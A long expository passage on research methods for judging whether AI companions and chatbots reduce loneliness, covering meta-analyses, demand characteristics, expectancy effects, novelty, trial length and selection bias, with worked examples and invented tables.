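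Which studies a review includes can matter as much as how it calculates the result. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) compared 14 reviews. One, based on 15 trials with young people, found a fairly large effect on depression (0.61) and essentially none on anxiety (0.06). A review by Feng and colleagues, also of young people, found similar effects on depression (0.43) and anxiety (0.37). A company could quote either review accurately, but its customers would get a very different impression depending on which one it chose.

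Broader reviews can include more trials, but their results are not specific to AI companions. Meier (2026), *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness*, accepted any digital technology, including video calls between people, but only seven randomised trials qualified, with 580 people in total. The average reduction in loneliness was 0.21, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.59, and the prediction interval included both a large benefit and a moderate harm. As in Feng's review, Egger's test indicated an asymmetric funnel plot and trim-and-fill estimated no missing studies, but seven trials are too few to draw firm conclusions from either test.

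A pooled result can also depend on one or two studies. *General-Purpose LLM Chatbots as Informal Step-0 Support* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2025) pooled four studies with 174 people in total and reports that chatbots improved social connectedness, which includes loneliness and perceived support, by a d of 1.29. An effect that large would make the average chatbot user better connected than about 90% of people without one, but the estimate depended heavily on individual studies. The paper also pooled surveys of 3,325 people and found no clear association between chatbot use and connectedness.

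Research on other ways of treating loneliness offers a rough check on such figures. *Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?*, a meta-analysis of 280 studies, found moderate effects for psychological treatments and small to moderate ones for programmes that offer social support or build social networks. When a few small studies suggest that an AI companion does better than all of these, their results are more likely to be exaggerated than accurate, although a companion could conceivably work that well.

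## Demand characteristics and expectations

Participants in studies of AI companions know what they have been given and can usually guess what it is meant to do. This could bias the results of nearly every study, and pooling those results does not remove the bias.

Suppose a university lends a companion robot to Joan, who is 80, lives alone and scores 46 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale. A student brings the robot, shows her how it works and stays for tea. Four weeks later the student returns with the same questionnaire, and Joan scores 42. Apart from the passage of time and regression to the mean, the drop has four possible explanations.

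| Why the score fell | Is Joan less lonely? | Would it happen to someone who bought the robot? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot was good company | Yes | Yes |
| She expected it to help, and the hope itself lifted her (an expectancy effect) | Yes | Perhaps, if the buyer is as hopeful |
| She sensed what the study was meant to find, and her answers moved that way (demand characteristics) | No | No |
| She liked the student and didn't want to seem ungrateful (politeness) | No | No |

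The questionnaire score is 42 in every case. All four may also contribute at once, with one point of the drop coming from the robot and three from other causes.

### The good subject

The term "demand characteristics" comes from Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), which defines them as all the cues that convey an experiment's hypothesis to participants. These cues include the recruitment advert, rumours about the research, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Orne wrote that if researchers give the same test before and after a treatment, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected".

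Orne had noticed how much people will do for an experimenter. When he asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they asked "Why?", but others who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" His team also gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to keep working. They were still going when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Even when people had to tear up each finished sheet before starting the next, they carried on for hours. These were informal trials with three or four people per group, but they suggest that a participant might go to some trouble to help an experimenter.

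Orne thought that most participants want the study to succeed, and that they play this "good subject" role largely without realising it. Joan could do this without lying. If she hesitates between "sometimes" and "rarely" on four questions, and each time picks the answer that suggests she has improved, her score falls by four points. Orne also suspected that when cues are very obvious, people notice the pressure and overcorrect in trying to be honest. So demand characteristics can make a companion look less helpful than it is, as well as more helpful.

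In his best-known demonstration, participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. One group first signed alarming release forms and saw a red panic button, as in sensory deprivation studies. The other ten people were told they were only a control group, and had no button. On 13 of 14 measures, the panic-button group differed from the controls in the direction expected from sensory deprivation, although neither group had undergone it. Six of the differences were significant at a lenient 10% level.

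Orne attributed this to demand characteristics, but some of those people may really have felt worse because they expected to. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither can most studies of AI companions.

### Why a control group doesn't solve the problem

No dummy pill can hide from Joan that she has a robot. A waitlist lets researchers subtract whatever happens to both groups, but having a robot and being told to wait create different pressures. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, express the problem as

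measured effect = true effect + distortion in the treatment group − distortion in the control group.

If both groups distort their answers by the same amount, the distortions cancel. But if people with robots understate their loneliness by two points and people on the waitlist answer frankly, a robot that does nothing will appear to reduce loneliness by two points. Randomisation does not prevent this, because the assignment itself causes the distortion.

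Self-reported wellbeing is particularly vulnerable to demand characteristics and expectations. A participant's blood pressure doesn't depend on whether she likes the researcher, but only she can report how lonely she is, and she has to do so in words as loose as "sometimes". Expectation can also change the feeling itself, and that effect is harder to isolate than a simple reporting error.

### Changing beliefs while the chatbot stays the same

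Researchers can test how much expectations matter by giving people the same product but describing it differently. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and judge whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, they told a randomly chosen third that the chatbot cared about its users, another third that it had no motives, and the rest that it would try to manipulate them. About half talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, and the others talked to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

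Participants then rated their agreement with various statements from 1 to 7. These are some of the averages from the study's supplementary tables.

| Chatbot and statement | Told it cared | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: "The agent is empathetic" | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3: "The agent is trustworthy" | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| GPT-3: effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
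| GPT-3: generally helpful | 4.96 | 4.24 | 4.50 |
| ELIZA: "The agent is empathetic" | 1.96 | 1.49 | 1.62 |
| ELIZA: effective mental health advice | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.09 |

With GPT-3, the description clearly affected ratings of empathy, trust and advice, but not of general helpfulness. Participants told that the chatbot cared rated its empathy 1.1 points higher than those told it had no motives (d of about 0.6), which is a large effect for a short description.

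However, telling people that a chatbot cares and then asking whether it is empathetic gives them a strong cue about the expected answer. The ELIZA results are some evidence that participants weren't just repeating what they had been told, since the same description did little to raise the ratings of a bad chatbot. But almost everyone gave ELIZA the lowest possible ratings, and people who would shade their answers to fit a cue may still refuse to call such a bad chatbot empathetic.

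Zewe reports in the MIT News article *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* that 88% of those told that the chatbot cared believed it, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative believed that. Zewe also describes a feedback loop in which people who believed that the chatbot cared wrote more positively and received more positive replies. Expectation could do real good this way, since a trusting user would get a kinder companion.

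The supplementary tables support the negative half of this loop better than the positive half. Among people who thought the GPT-3 chatbot was manipulative, both the users' and the chatbot's messages became more negative as the conversation went on. Among those who thought it cared, the users' messages showed no clear trend, and the chatbot's became more positive on only one of two measures. In this analysis, the researchers grouped people by what they ended up believing, which wasn't randomly assigned, so some may have decided the chatbot was manipulative because the conversation had gone badly.

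Nobody in this experiment filled in a wellbeing questionnaire, so it can't show that a hopeful description makes people less lonely. The Harvard experiments came closer to testing this. Loneliness fell somewhat more among people who believed the companion chatbot was human than among those who knew it was a chatbot, but the comparison is too weak to settle the question.

In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), 150 users and 23 therapists rated AI answers to patients' questions as clearer, more respectful and more supportive than therapists' answers, but both groups preferred support from a human therapist. The study didn't vary what participants believed about who was replying, so it doesn't measure an expectancy effect. But it suggests that high ratings of a chatbot's replies are a poor guide to how much comfort people would take from them.

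### How large demand effects are

In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles and colleagues combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% interval 0.12 to 0.31). That is about 2 points on the UCLA scale, which is half of Joan's improvement and about two-thirds of the 3.1-point benefit in the BOCCO emo trial in Tokyo, though researchers in that trial are not known to have told participants what result to expect.

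Effects vary widely around the average. The prediction interval for a new setting runs from −0.46, a moderate shift away from the hypothesis, to 0.89, a large shift towards it. This fits Orne's suspicion that cues can backfire, and it means we can't correct a companion study by subtracting the average of 0.21.

Several large experiments have found much weaker demand effects. For *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments in online surveys of more than 12,000 people and told some participants the hypothesis in advance. Telling them didn't make the results any more favourable to it. The researchers then offered a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among Mechanical Turk workers, this increased one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about five, but it made no difference in samples from a survey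 company.

Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025). They told some of their 2,254 participants what each study was meant to find. This changed what people believed about the study, but not their behaviour, judgments or attitudes. The economists de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude in their review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), that the likely impact of these effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

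This is more reassuring about anonymous online experiments than about Joan. Mummolo and Peterson found that many participants couldn't pick the hypothesis out of a list minutes after reading it, so inattention probably protected the results. Joan has had a reminder of the hypothesis on her kitchen table for four weeks. Mummolo and Peterson also explain that we should expect demand effects least in automated surveys, because in laboratory research they come mainly from subtle cues that experimenters give in person. Most robot studies involve someone who deals with participants in person.

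Asking the same questions before and after raises a similar difficulty. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that survey researchers could largely dismiss this concern. But *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* objects that their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with fairly experienced survey-takers.

Demand characteristics don't guarantee a favourable result in companion research. In the trial that compared Replika with word games, participants knew they were using a companion and spoke to a researcher over Zoom, yet they reported no clear reduction in loneliness. In the French experiment, people who had daily conversations with AI reported becoming lonelier. Demand characteristics could still have hidden a small harm in the Replika trial, and participants in the French experiment who had read alarming news about chatbots could have exaggerated the harm.

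A distortion of around 0.1 seems a sensible guess for an anonymous online trial. Nobody has measured the distortion when a friendly visitor lends and collects a robot, but it could plausibly be large enough to explain a benefit of 0.3.

### Pushing answers both ways

Researchers can't observe how much pressure a participant feels to meet their expectations, but they can add pressure and measure how much the participant's answers change. De Quidt and colleagues tested this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, using 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. The researchers told some participants that they expected them to do more of something than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. With a stronger message that began "You will do us a favor if", the gap averaged 0.6.

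The true answer should lie between the two groups' results if people on average move towards what the researchers ask for, and if the researchers' message is at least as strong as any pressure the study already creates.

In an invented example, people complete a loneliness questionnaire on which higher scores mean more loneliness. After four weeks, the researchers use a sentence at the top of the questionnaire to tell some people in each group which way they expect their answers to go.

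| | "We expect less loneliness" | No message | "We expect more loneliness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 41 | 42 | 43 |
| Waitlist | 45.5 | 46 | 46.5 |

Without any message, the robot's apparent benefit is 46 − 42 = 4 points. If we choose the messages that work against the robot, the waitlist group's true average could be as low as 45.5 and the robot group's as high as 43, so the smallest benefit compatible with these results is 45.5 − 43 = 2.5 points. The largest is 46.5 − 41 = 5.5 points. If the two assumptions hold, demand characteristics can't explain the whole effect.

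Now suppose the researchers had used the stronger message and it moved answers by 3 points in each direction. The robot group's score could be anywhere from 39 to 45, and the waitlist group's from 43 to 49. The benefit could then be anywhere from −2 to 10 points, so there might be no benefit.

De Quidt and colleagues think the mild message is enough for most studies, because it is more explicit than the hints participants usually get. But in companion research, one sentence on a form may influence participants less than a month of kindness from a student. If so, the true benefit could lie outside the narrow range, and only the wide range would be safe to rely on.

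Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tried to produce wrong conclusions by asking participants for higher answers in one condition and lower answers in the comparison condition. Real effects survived, such as people demanding more to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay for it. Where there was no effect, the requests created one in large online samples. This suggests that experimenter demand is unlikely to hide the benefit of a companion that works well, but could make a companion that does nothing appear to help.

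The method also needs many participants. With a standard deviation of 10, each of the four groups that get a message would need about 130 people to distinguish a smallest benefit of 2.5 points from zero. An easier option is to repeat a few questions with a message at the end of the study, and de Quidt and colleagues found that this gives similar results.

Bounding accounts only for what people think the researchers want. If hope has made Joan feel better, her true score is lower, and bounding will correctly leave that improvement in.

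### Other remedies

The easiest precaution is neutral recruitment. An advert for "a study of daily life at home" reveals less about the hypothesis than one headed "Can a robot make you less lonely?", and the questionnaire can mix questions about loneliness with others about sleep, meals and television. Researchers still have to tell participants that they will get a robot, and participants will form their own ideas about what it is meant to do.

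Researchers can at least find out what participants concluded about the study's purpose. Orne recommended starting with an open question about what the experiment was for and refusing to accept "I don't know". He warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which the participant pretends not to have guessed and the experimenter is glad to believe it. He also proposed a test that would suit companion research. Researchers would show the robot to lonely people who never receive one, describe the four weeks, and ask them to complete the UCLA scale as if they had taken part. If their imagined scores also fell by four points, that would show that someone could produce Joan's improvement by guessing, though hers could still be real.

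Independent assessors mainly reduce answers given out of politeness. A participant can be franker with a stranger on the phone who has no connection with the robot and doesn't know who received one. Some studies have done nearly the opposite. ElliQ asked its users the survey questions itself, and staff from the company providing BOCCO emo handed out the questionnaires. But even a neutral interviewer depends on the participant's account of her own loneliness, and she may reveal in the first minute that she received a robot.

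Researchers can also measure expectations by telling participants which activity they will do, then asking how much they think it will help. If people with robots expect far more benefit than people with puzzle books, the comparison is uneven. Adjusting for the difference afterwards only partly solves the problem, because hopeful people may differ in other ways, such as being more sociable. It would be better to randomise expectations too. A random half of each group could hear an encouraging description of their activity and the other half a plain one, which would show how much the description affects the results with and without a robot.

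An inactive version of the product keeps the visits and the physical object the same for both groups, as the quiet LOVOT would have done. It balances expectations only if people find it convincing. Orne noted that patients can recognise a dummy pill because it lacks the side effects they see in others, and Joan would soon notice that her robot never answered. Disappointment might then make her lonelier, which would make the working version look more effective than it is. For chatbots, a competent assistant without the warmth is probably a better comparison than an obviously useless program. Researchers should also ask participants which version they think they had.

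Behavioural outcomes, such as how often Joan phones her sister or goes to a lunch club, are harder to distort than answers on a form, though participants can still change their behaviour to please the researcher. People who will add up digits for five hours because an experimenter asked will also talk to a robot every day, so using the product is weak evidence that it helps. Phone records from the month after the student's last visit would be more convincing. But someone can go out more and still feel lonely, so behavioural measures can support a loneliness score without replacing it.

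### Whether a benefit from expectation counts

If Joan feels less lonely because she hoped to, she is still less lonely. She has no reason to care whether the robot's conversation or her own optimism helped, and a doctor or daughter deciding whether to get her one might not care either. For that decision, the useful comparison is between having the robot and not having it, with any effect of her optimism counted as part of the benefit. But if Joan changed her answers only to please the researchers, they aren't evidence of a benefit, because she is as lonely as before.

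A company that says its AI reduces loneliness is also claiming that the AI itself causes the improvement. If Joan felt better because her hopes were raised, and a warm introduction and a houseplant would have raised them just as much, the AI added nothing and she could have had the same benefit for a few pounds. To support the company's claim, a trial has to compare the robot with something people expect to help just as much.

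What Joan has to believe also matters. A seller can honestly tell her "some people find this helps" if that is true. Telling her "it cares about you" may work better, judging by the MIT experiment, but she would be relying on a claim the seller has no good grounds to make. Zewe reports the researchers' concern that such descriptions could lead people to trust a chatbot too much and follow bad advice. A lonely person who believes that a product cares about her may also be slower to stop paying for it, or to tell anyone when it upsets her, and a loneliness score taken after four weeks would not show either effect.

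## Novelty and the length of studies

Joan had had the robot in her home for only four weeks when she filled in her second questionnaire. She may still have been finding out what it could do and showing it to visitors. A novelty effect is a benefit or burst of use that comes from a product being new and fades as the product becomes familiar. If novelty caused Joan's improvement, the improvement might be gone by the summer, and a four-week study would end too soon to show this.

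Most of the randomised trials described so far lasted between ten days and ten weeks. Trials this short can overestimate a benefit that later fades or miss one that takes months to develop.

### Why one measurement isn't enough

Besides novelty, one reason a measured benefit might change over time is habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that is repeated. Habituation is one way for novelty to wear off, but it needn't remove the whole benefit. You may stop noticing how comfortable a new mattress is and still sleep better on it. Habituation also tends to reverse after a break, but a break doesn't make a product new again.

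A benefit could also grow because the user comes to trust the companion and builds a shared history with it. Attrition can make a benefit appear to grow too, since the average among those who remain will rise if people who get nothing from the product drop out.

The table shows invented results for a robot under each of five explanations. Each number is how many points lower the robot's users score than a control group on the UCLA Loneliness Scale.

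| Explanation | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 12 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady benefit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Novelty effect | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Habituation that levels off | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Deepening relationship | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unhelped users dropping out | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A trial that measured loneliness only at week 4 would find a benefit of 3 points in all five cases, which is about what Murayama and Takase found in Tokyo. Measuring at week 2 instead would do little to distinguish the cases, because the benefits would lie between about 2 and 5 points, and the Tokyo interval of 0.4 to 5.9 covers that whole range.

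The last row assumes that 90 people get the robot, which lowers loneliness by 6 points for 30 of them and does nothing for the other 60. The average benefit is 2 points. If 30 of the unhelped people have left by week 4, 15 more by week 12 and another 9 by week 26, the average among those who remain rises to 3, then 4, then 5. Nobody's benefit has changed, and the average for the original 90 is still 2. Researchers can't distinguish this pattern from a deepening relationship by taking more measurements unless they also keep measuring the people who stop using the robot.

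It is hard to keep participants in a long study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, of whom only 439 (37%) answered again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers sensibly kept them in the main analysis and recorded their use as zero. For the 743 who didn't reply, they used a Heckman correction, which models who is likely to respond and adjusts the results accordingly. But the adjustment depends on assumptions about people whose later wellbeing nobody measured.

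### Robots after the first few months

Interest in robots often falls at first, but it doesn't always keep falling. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months and collected data six times (*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, 2016). Users' opinions of the robot dropped initially and rose later. The researchers attribute the rise to people tending to like things more as they become familiar, although dissatisfied users dropping out could produce a similar rise.

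The decline may also affect some features more than others. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) reports that families soon lost interest in a robot's jokes and dances but kept up its core activities better. The families felt that the jokes and dances had still helped children connect with the robot and get into a routine. This supports the argument in *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction* that novelty is part of how people come to know a robot, not just noise in the data. Brief enthusiasm could do lasting good if it starts a useful habit.

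These studies mainly tracked use and opinions. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) also tracked loneliness. The researchers gave a small talking robot, RoBoHoN, to five women aged 85 to 90 who lived alone and had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. These are their scores on the UCLA loneliness scale.

| | Before | 4 months | 8 months | 13 months | 18 months |
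|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 51 | 43 | 39 | 45 | 48 |
| Woman 2 | 39 | 44 | 43 | 42 | 35 |
| Woman 3 | 45 | 29 | 30 | 22 | 33 |
| Woman 4 | 47 | 42 | 46 | 43 | 45 |
| Woman 5 | 34 | 22 | 24 | 28 | 26 |
| Average | 43.2 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 37.4 |

Nagata and colleagues write that the early reductions in loneliness didn't last and that this fits a novelty effect, but the scores fit a mostly lasting improvement at least as well. The average was 7.2 points below the starting value after four months and still 5.8 points below it after 18 months. Their description fits women 1 and 4, but women 3 and 5 kept most of their improvement.

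The results don't show that the robot caused the change, because there was no control group, and woman 5 had also begun to attend day care more often and see more of her family. The robot also wasn't new to the women. They had already had it for two to five months and then spent two months without it, so some may have scored as lonelier at the start because they missed it.

Four of the five wanted to keep the robot. Woman 5, who found its conversation repetitive, did not, even though her loneliness had fallen by 8 points. Woman 1 wanted to keep it although her loneliness had almost returned to its starting level. Asking people whether they want to keep a companion is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether it still helps them.

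Evidence on Hyodol, a Korean robot doll with the persona of a grandchild, is mixed. Nagata and colleagues cite a study in which depressive symptoms had fallen after three months, but the improvement was no longer evident after six. *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* reports less depression and loneliness after about six months. However, among the 14 participants diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms, average loneliness hardly changed, from 49.1 to 48.4. Fourteen people are too few to show that the robot didn't help this group, but we can't assume that it helps the people who most need it.

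### Repeated conversations with chatbots

Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis (2021) tested whether people could become friends with Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won a prize for the world's best social chatbot four times. Their 118 participants, mostly students according to Tilburg University, talked to it seven times over three weeks. Feelings such as intimacy and social attraction declined from one conversation to the next, whereas friendship usually grows as people get to know each other.

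Other researchers have found the opposite. In *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner*, adults had ten sessions with the robot Pepper over five weeks. They told it more about themselves over time and became less lonely. In *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, researchers interviewed 25 Replika users over 12 weeks and found that relationships formed gradually, though in very different ways.

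Replika may be better company than Mitsuku, but the participants also differed. Croes and Antheunis assigned people to Mitsuku, while the Replika users had chosen their chatbot themselves. Guingrich and Graziano report that the Replika research counted anyone who had used the app for up to eight weeks as a new user. People who got bored in the first few days would have left before the interviews began.

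In the controlled Replika study that PsyPost describes, users were still less lonely than the control group after five months, which is the best evidence here that the benefit is not purely short-lived.

The number of conversations matters as well as the number of weeks. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot once a week for a month, which is about as many conversations as a keen Replika user might have in a day. A month-long study like this could end before the novelty wears off.

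### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a way to communicate (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything the person liked). A personal conversation might be about what the user was grateful for, and a non-personal one about how historical events shaped technology.

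Participants exchanged over 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive or harmful use.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people who spoke with the chatbot in either voice were less lonely at the end than people who typed, and that those who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything. But the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

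The original differences were questionable because the researchers had adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which depended on which version they were assigned. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people who typed averaged 4.4. Adjusting for usage therefore compares a typical voice user with an unusually keen text user. If the keenest users tend to become lonelier for some other reason, the voice will look beneficial even if it has no effect.

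The revised result is fairly informative. A 95% interval for the difference in loneliness would extend only about 0.1 standard deviations on either side, given about 327 people for each way of communicating and Russell's correlation of 0.73 between first and last scores. So a voice probably makes little difference to loneliness when people use it for five or six minutes a day for a month.

The trial can't show whether ChatGPT is better or worse than no chatbot, because every group used it. Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. OpenAI says the trial was designed to test particular features and types of use, and comparing groups of chatbot users suits that purpose.

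The finding that attracted most attention was that people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on it. Random assignment doesn't support this link, because participants chose how far to go beyond the required five minutes, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Fortune (2025) accurately reported that frequent use "may be linked to" loneliness, but it also described the study as a randomised controlled trial, so readers could easily assume that random assignment supports the link.

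Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or something else may have caused both. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have become lonelier and had more evenings free to chat. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this doesn't account for events during the month. A better test would randomly assign some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

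The trial also provides little evidence about novelty. Average use stayed close to five minutes a day, but participants had been told to use the chatbot for that long. An assigned minimum can hide a loss of interest that would have led ordinary users to delete the app.

### Friendly and unfriendly versions of the same chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured enjoyment, attachment and mental health separately. The study recruited 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex and race, to have a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the study.

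The team made five versions of the language model Llama 3.1, some warmer and some colder. They did this by adding or subtracting different amounts of a steering vector, a set of numbers that alters the model's internal calculations and so changes its replies. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed an interest in building a relationship. The coldest was formal and impersonal. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

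The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. The first five outcomes use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Average difference, warm minus cold | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | The lift from the warm versions shrank |
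| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell overall, and faster with warmth |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose overall, and faster with warmth |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | Measured only at the start and end |
| Social health, including loneliness | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | Measured only at the start and end |

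The gap in the first row narrowed partly because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, which looks like a novelty effect. But more than half of the narrowing came from people growing to like the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per session. If the researchers had tested only a warm chatbot, they would have seen a small decline in enjoyment and missed the rise in ratings of the cold ones.

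People enjoyed the warm versions less as time went on but became sadder about the conversations ending, which suggests growing attachment. Their mental health was no better than that of people who used cold versions, and the intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small benefits from warmth over four weeks.

The increase in sadness is weaker evidence of growing attachment than it looks, because it came mainly in the last week, when the conversations were about to end for good. By then, a question about being sad that the week's conversations were finished was also a question about the permanent ending, so the rise may not reflect a gradual change. The difference between the warm and cold versions is more convincing, because both groups faced the same ending.

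Kirk and colleagues also classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because their attachment rose while their enjoyment fell. This is a poor estimate of how many people were becoming dependent, because ratings go up and down by chance. Some people would fit the pattern even if nothing had changed, and the final week would add more. The comparison between groups is again more useful. The researchers estimate that one extra person shows the pattern for every 23 who get a warm chatbot instead of a cold one.

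Like Fang's trial, this one had no randomly assigned group without a chatbot. The researchers ran a separate study in which 1,506 people had one session with the AI and answered the health questions again after a month without it. Compared with them, people who discussed politics with the AI every day ended the month with slightly better emotional health (0.09 standard deviations), and people who discussed emotional matters were about the same (0.01). But people weren't randomly assigned to one study or the other, so other differences between the groups could explain these results.

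In the main trial, people randomly assigned to discuss emotional matters had worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics (−0.06, interval −0.11 to −0.01). The difference is very small, but it is in the same direction as the result of the French experiment with daily personal conversations.

### How long a study should run

One Hyodol study found a benefit at three months but not at six, which is a good reason to run studies for at least six months. Researchers could measure loneliness before participants receive the companion and again after 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 26 weeks. The early measurements would catch a peak, and the later ones would show whether the benefit disappears, levels off or grows. Participants should answer the questions well before or after any session with the companion, and everyone should answer them, including people who have stopped using it.

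The control group needs to answer questions on the same schedule, because repeated questions can affect people, as in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long study. It also has to go without the product throughout the study. In Tokyo, the control group got the robot after four weeks, which was fair to them but left no one to compare the first group with after that.

A study of novelty also needs enough people to detect a change in the benefit. Suppose a companion lowers loneliness by d = 0.3 at week 4 and researchers want to know whether any of that remains at week 26. If r is the correlation between the scores at those two times, the number of people needed per group for 80% power is

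n = 15.7 × 2(1 − r) / (change in d)².

With r = 0.73, a trial needs about 94 people per group to detect the complete loss of the benefit, and about 377 to detect the loss of half of it. It would have to recruit more than that, because these figures count only people who still answer questionnaires after six months.

At that point, researchers could randomly choose half of the companion group to give the product up, then measure everyone again after 1, 4 and 12 weeks. If loneliness doesn't change in those who give it up, either the benefit had already gone or the product had led to something that lasts without it, such as a weekly lunch with a neighbour. Comparing them with the original control group would show which. If loneliness rises to the control group's level and stays there, the product was still helping, but only while people had it. A brief rise above that level would suggest that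 people missed the product, so measuring only in the first week would be misleading.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, studied 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who already had a robot called Qrobot at home. For eight weeks, a randomly chosen group kept the robot while the others went without it. Children who kept it became less anxious, but those without it improved more in social motivation, understanding emotions and empathy towards other people.

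Meng and colleagues suggest that the children may have directed some of their social interest at the robot, and that removing it turned them back towards people. The researchers recognise that parents may also have spent more time with a child whose robot had just gone. The trial was small and had no group that had never owned the robot, so it can't show whether those children would have been better off without one from the start. Researchers should measure more than one outcome after removal, because a study of anxiety alone would have favoured keeping the robot.

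Taking a companion away can also hurt people. Nagata and colleagues recommend planning for distress when a robot has to be removed, especially with vulnerable users. Researchers should tell participants at the start that they may have to give the companion up, and could offer it back after the last questionnaire.

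## Who chooses companions and who keeps using them

In most of the trials described so far, researchers decided who got a companion and for how long, whereas in ordinary life people make these choices themselves. Much of the research cited as evidence of harm comes from observing people who chose for themselves. To interpret it, we have to separate the effects of using a companion from differences between the people who start, continue and stop using one.

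### A harmless app that looks harmful

Suppose an app with no effect on loneliness launches in a town of 1,000 people. Half of them score 50 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale and the other half score 36. The app appeals to 40% of the lonelier half and 10% of the others.

| | People scoring 50 | People scoring 36 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the app | 200 | 50 | 47.2 |
| Don't use it | 300 | 450 | 41.6 |

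The users are 5.6 points lonelier than the non-users, a d of 0.56 if the standard deviation is 10. The whole gap comes from selection, meaning differences between the two groups that existed before anyone downloaded the app. This is also reverse causation, because loneliness led people to use the app. Selection can also work through factors other than loneliness. For instance, people on night shifts may have fewer friends and more reason to chat with an AI at night.

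If researchers knew everyone's loneliness score from before the launch, they could compare users with non-users who had been equally lonely, and the gap would vanish. Often they only have a rough substitute, such as how many close friends someone has. Suppose 80% of the lonelier people have few friends and 80% of the others have many. The app's users would still be 3 points lonelier than non-users among people with few friends, and 5 points lonelier among people with many. So a link between app use and loneliness that remains "after adjusting for social network" may still be entirely due to selection.

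Reverse causation can continue after someone starts using an app. People may chat more in a bad month, as some heavy users in the trial by Fang and colleagues may have done.

### A useless app that looks helpful

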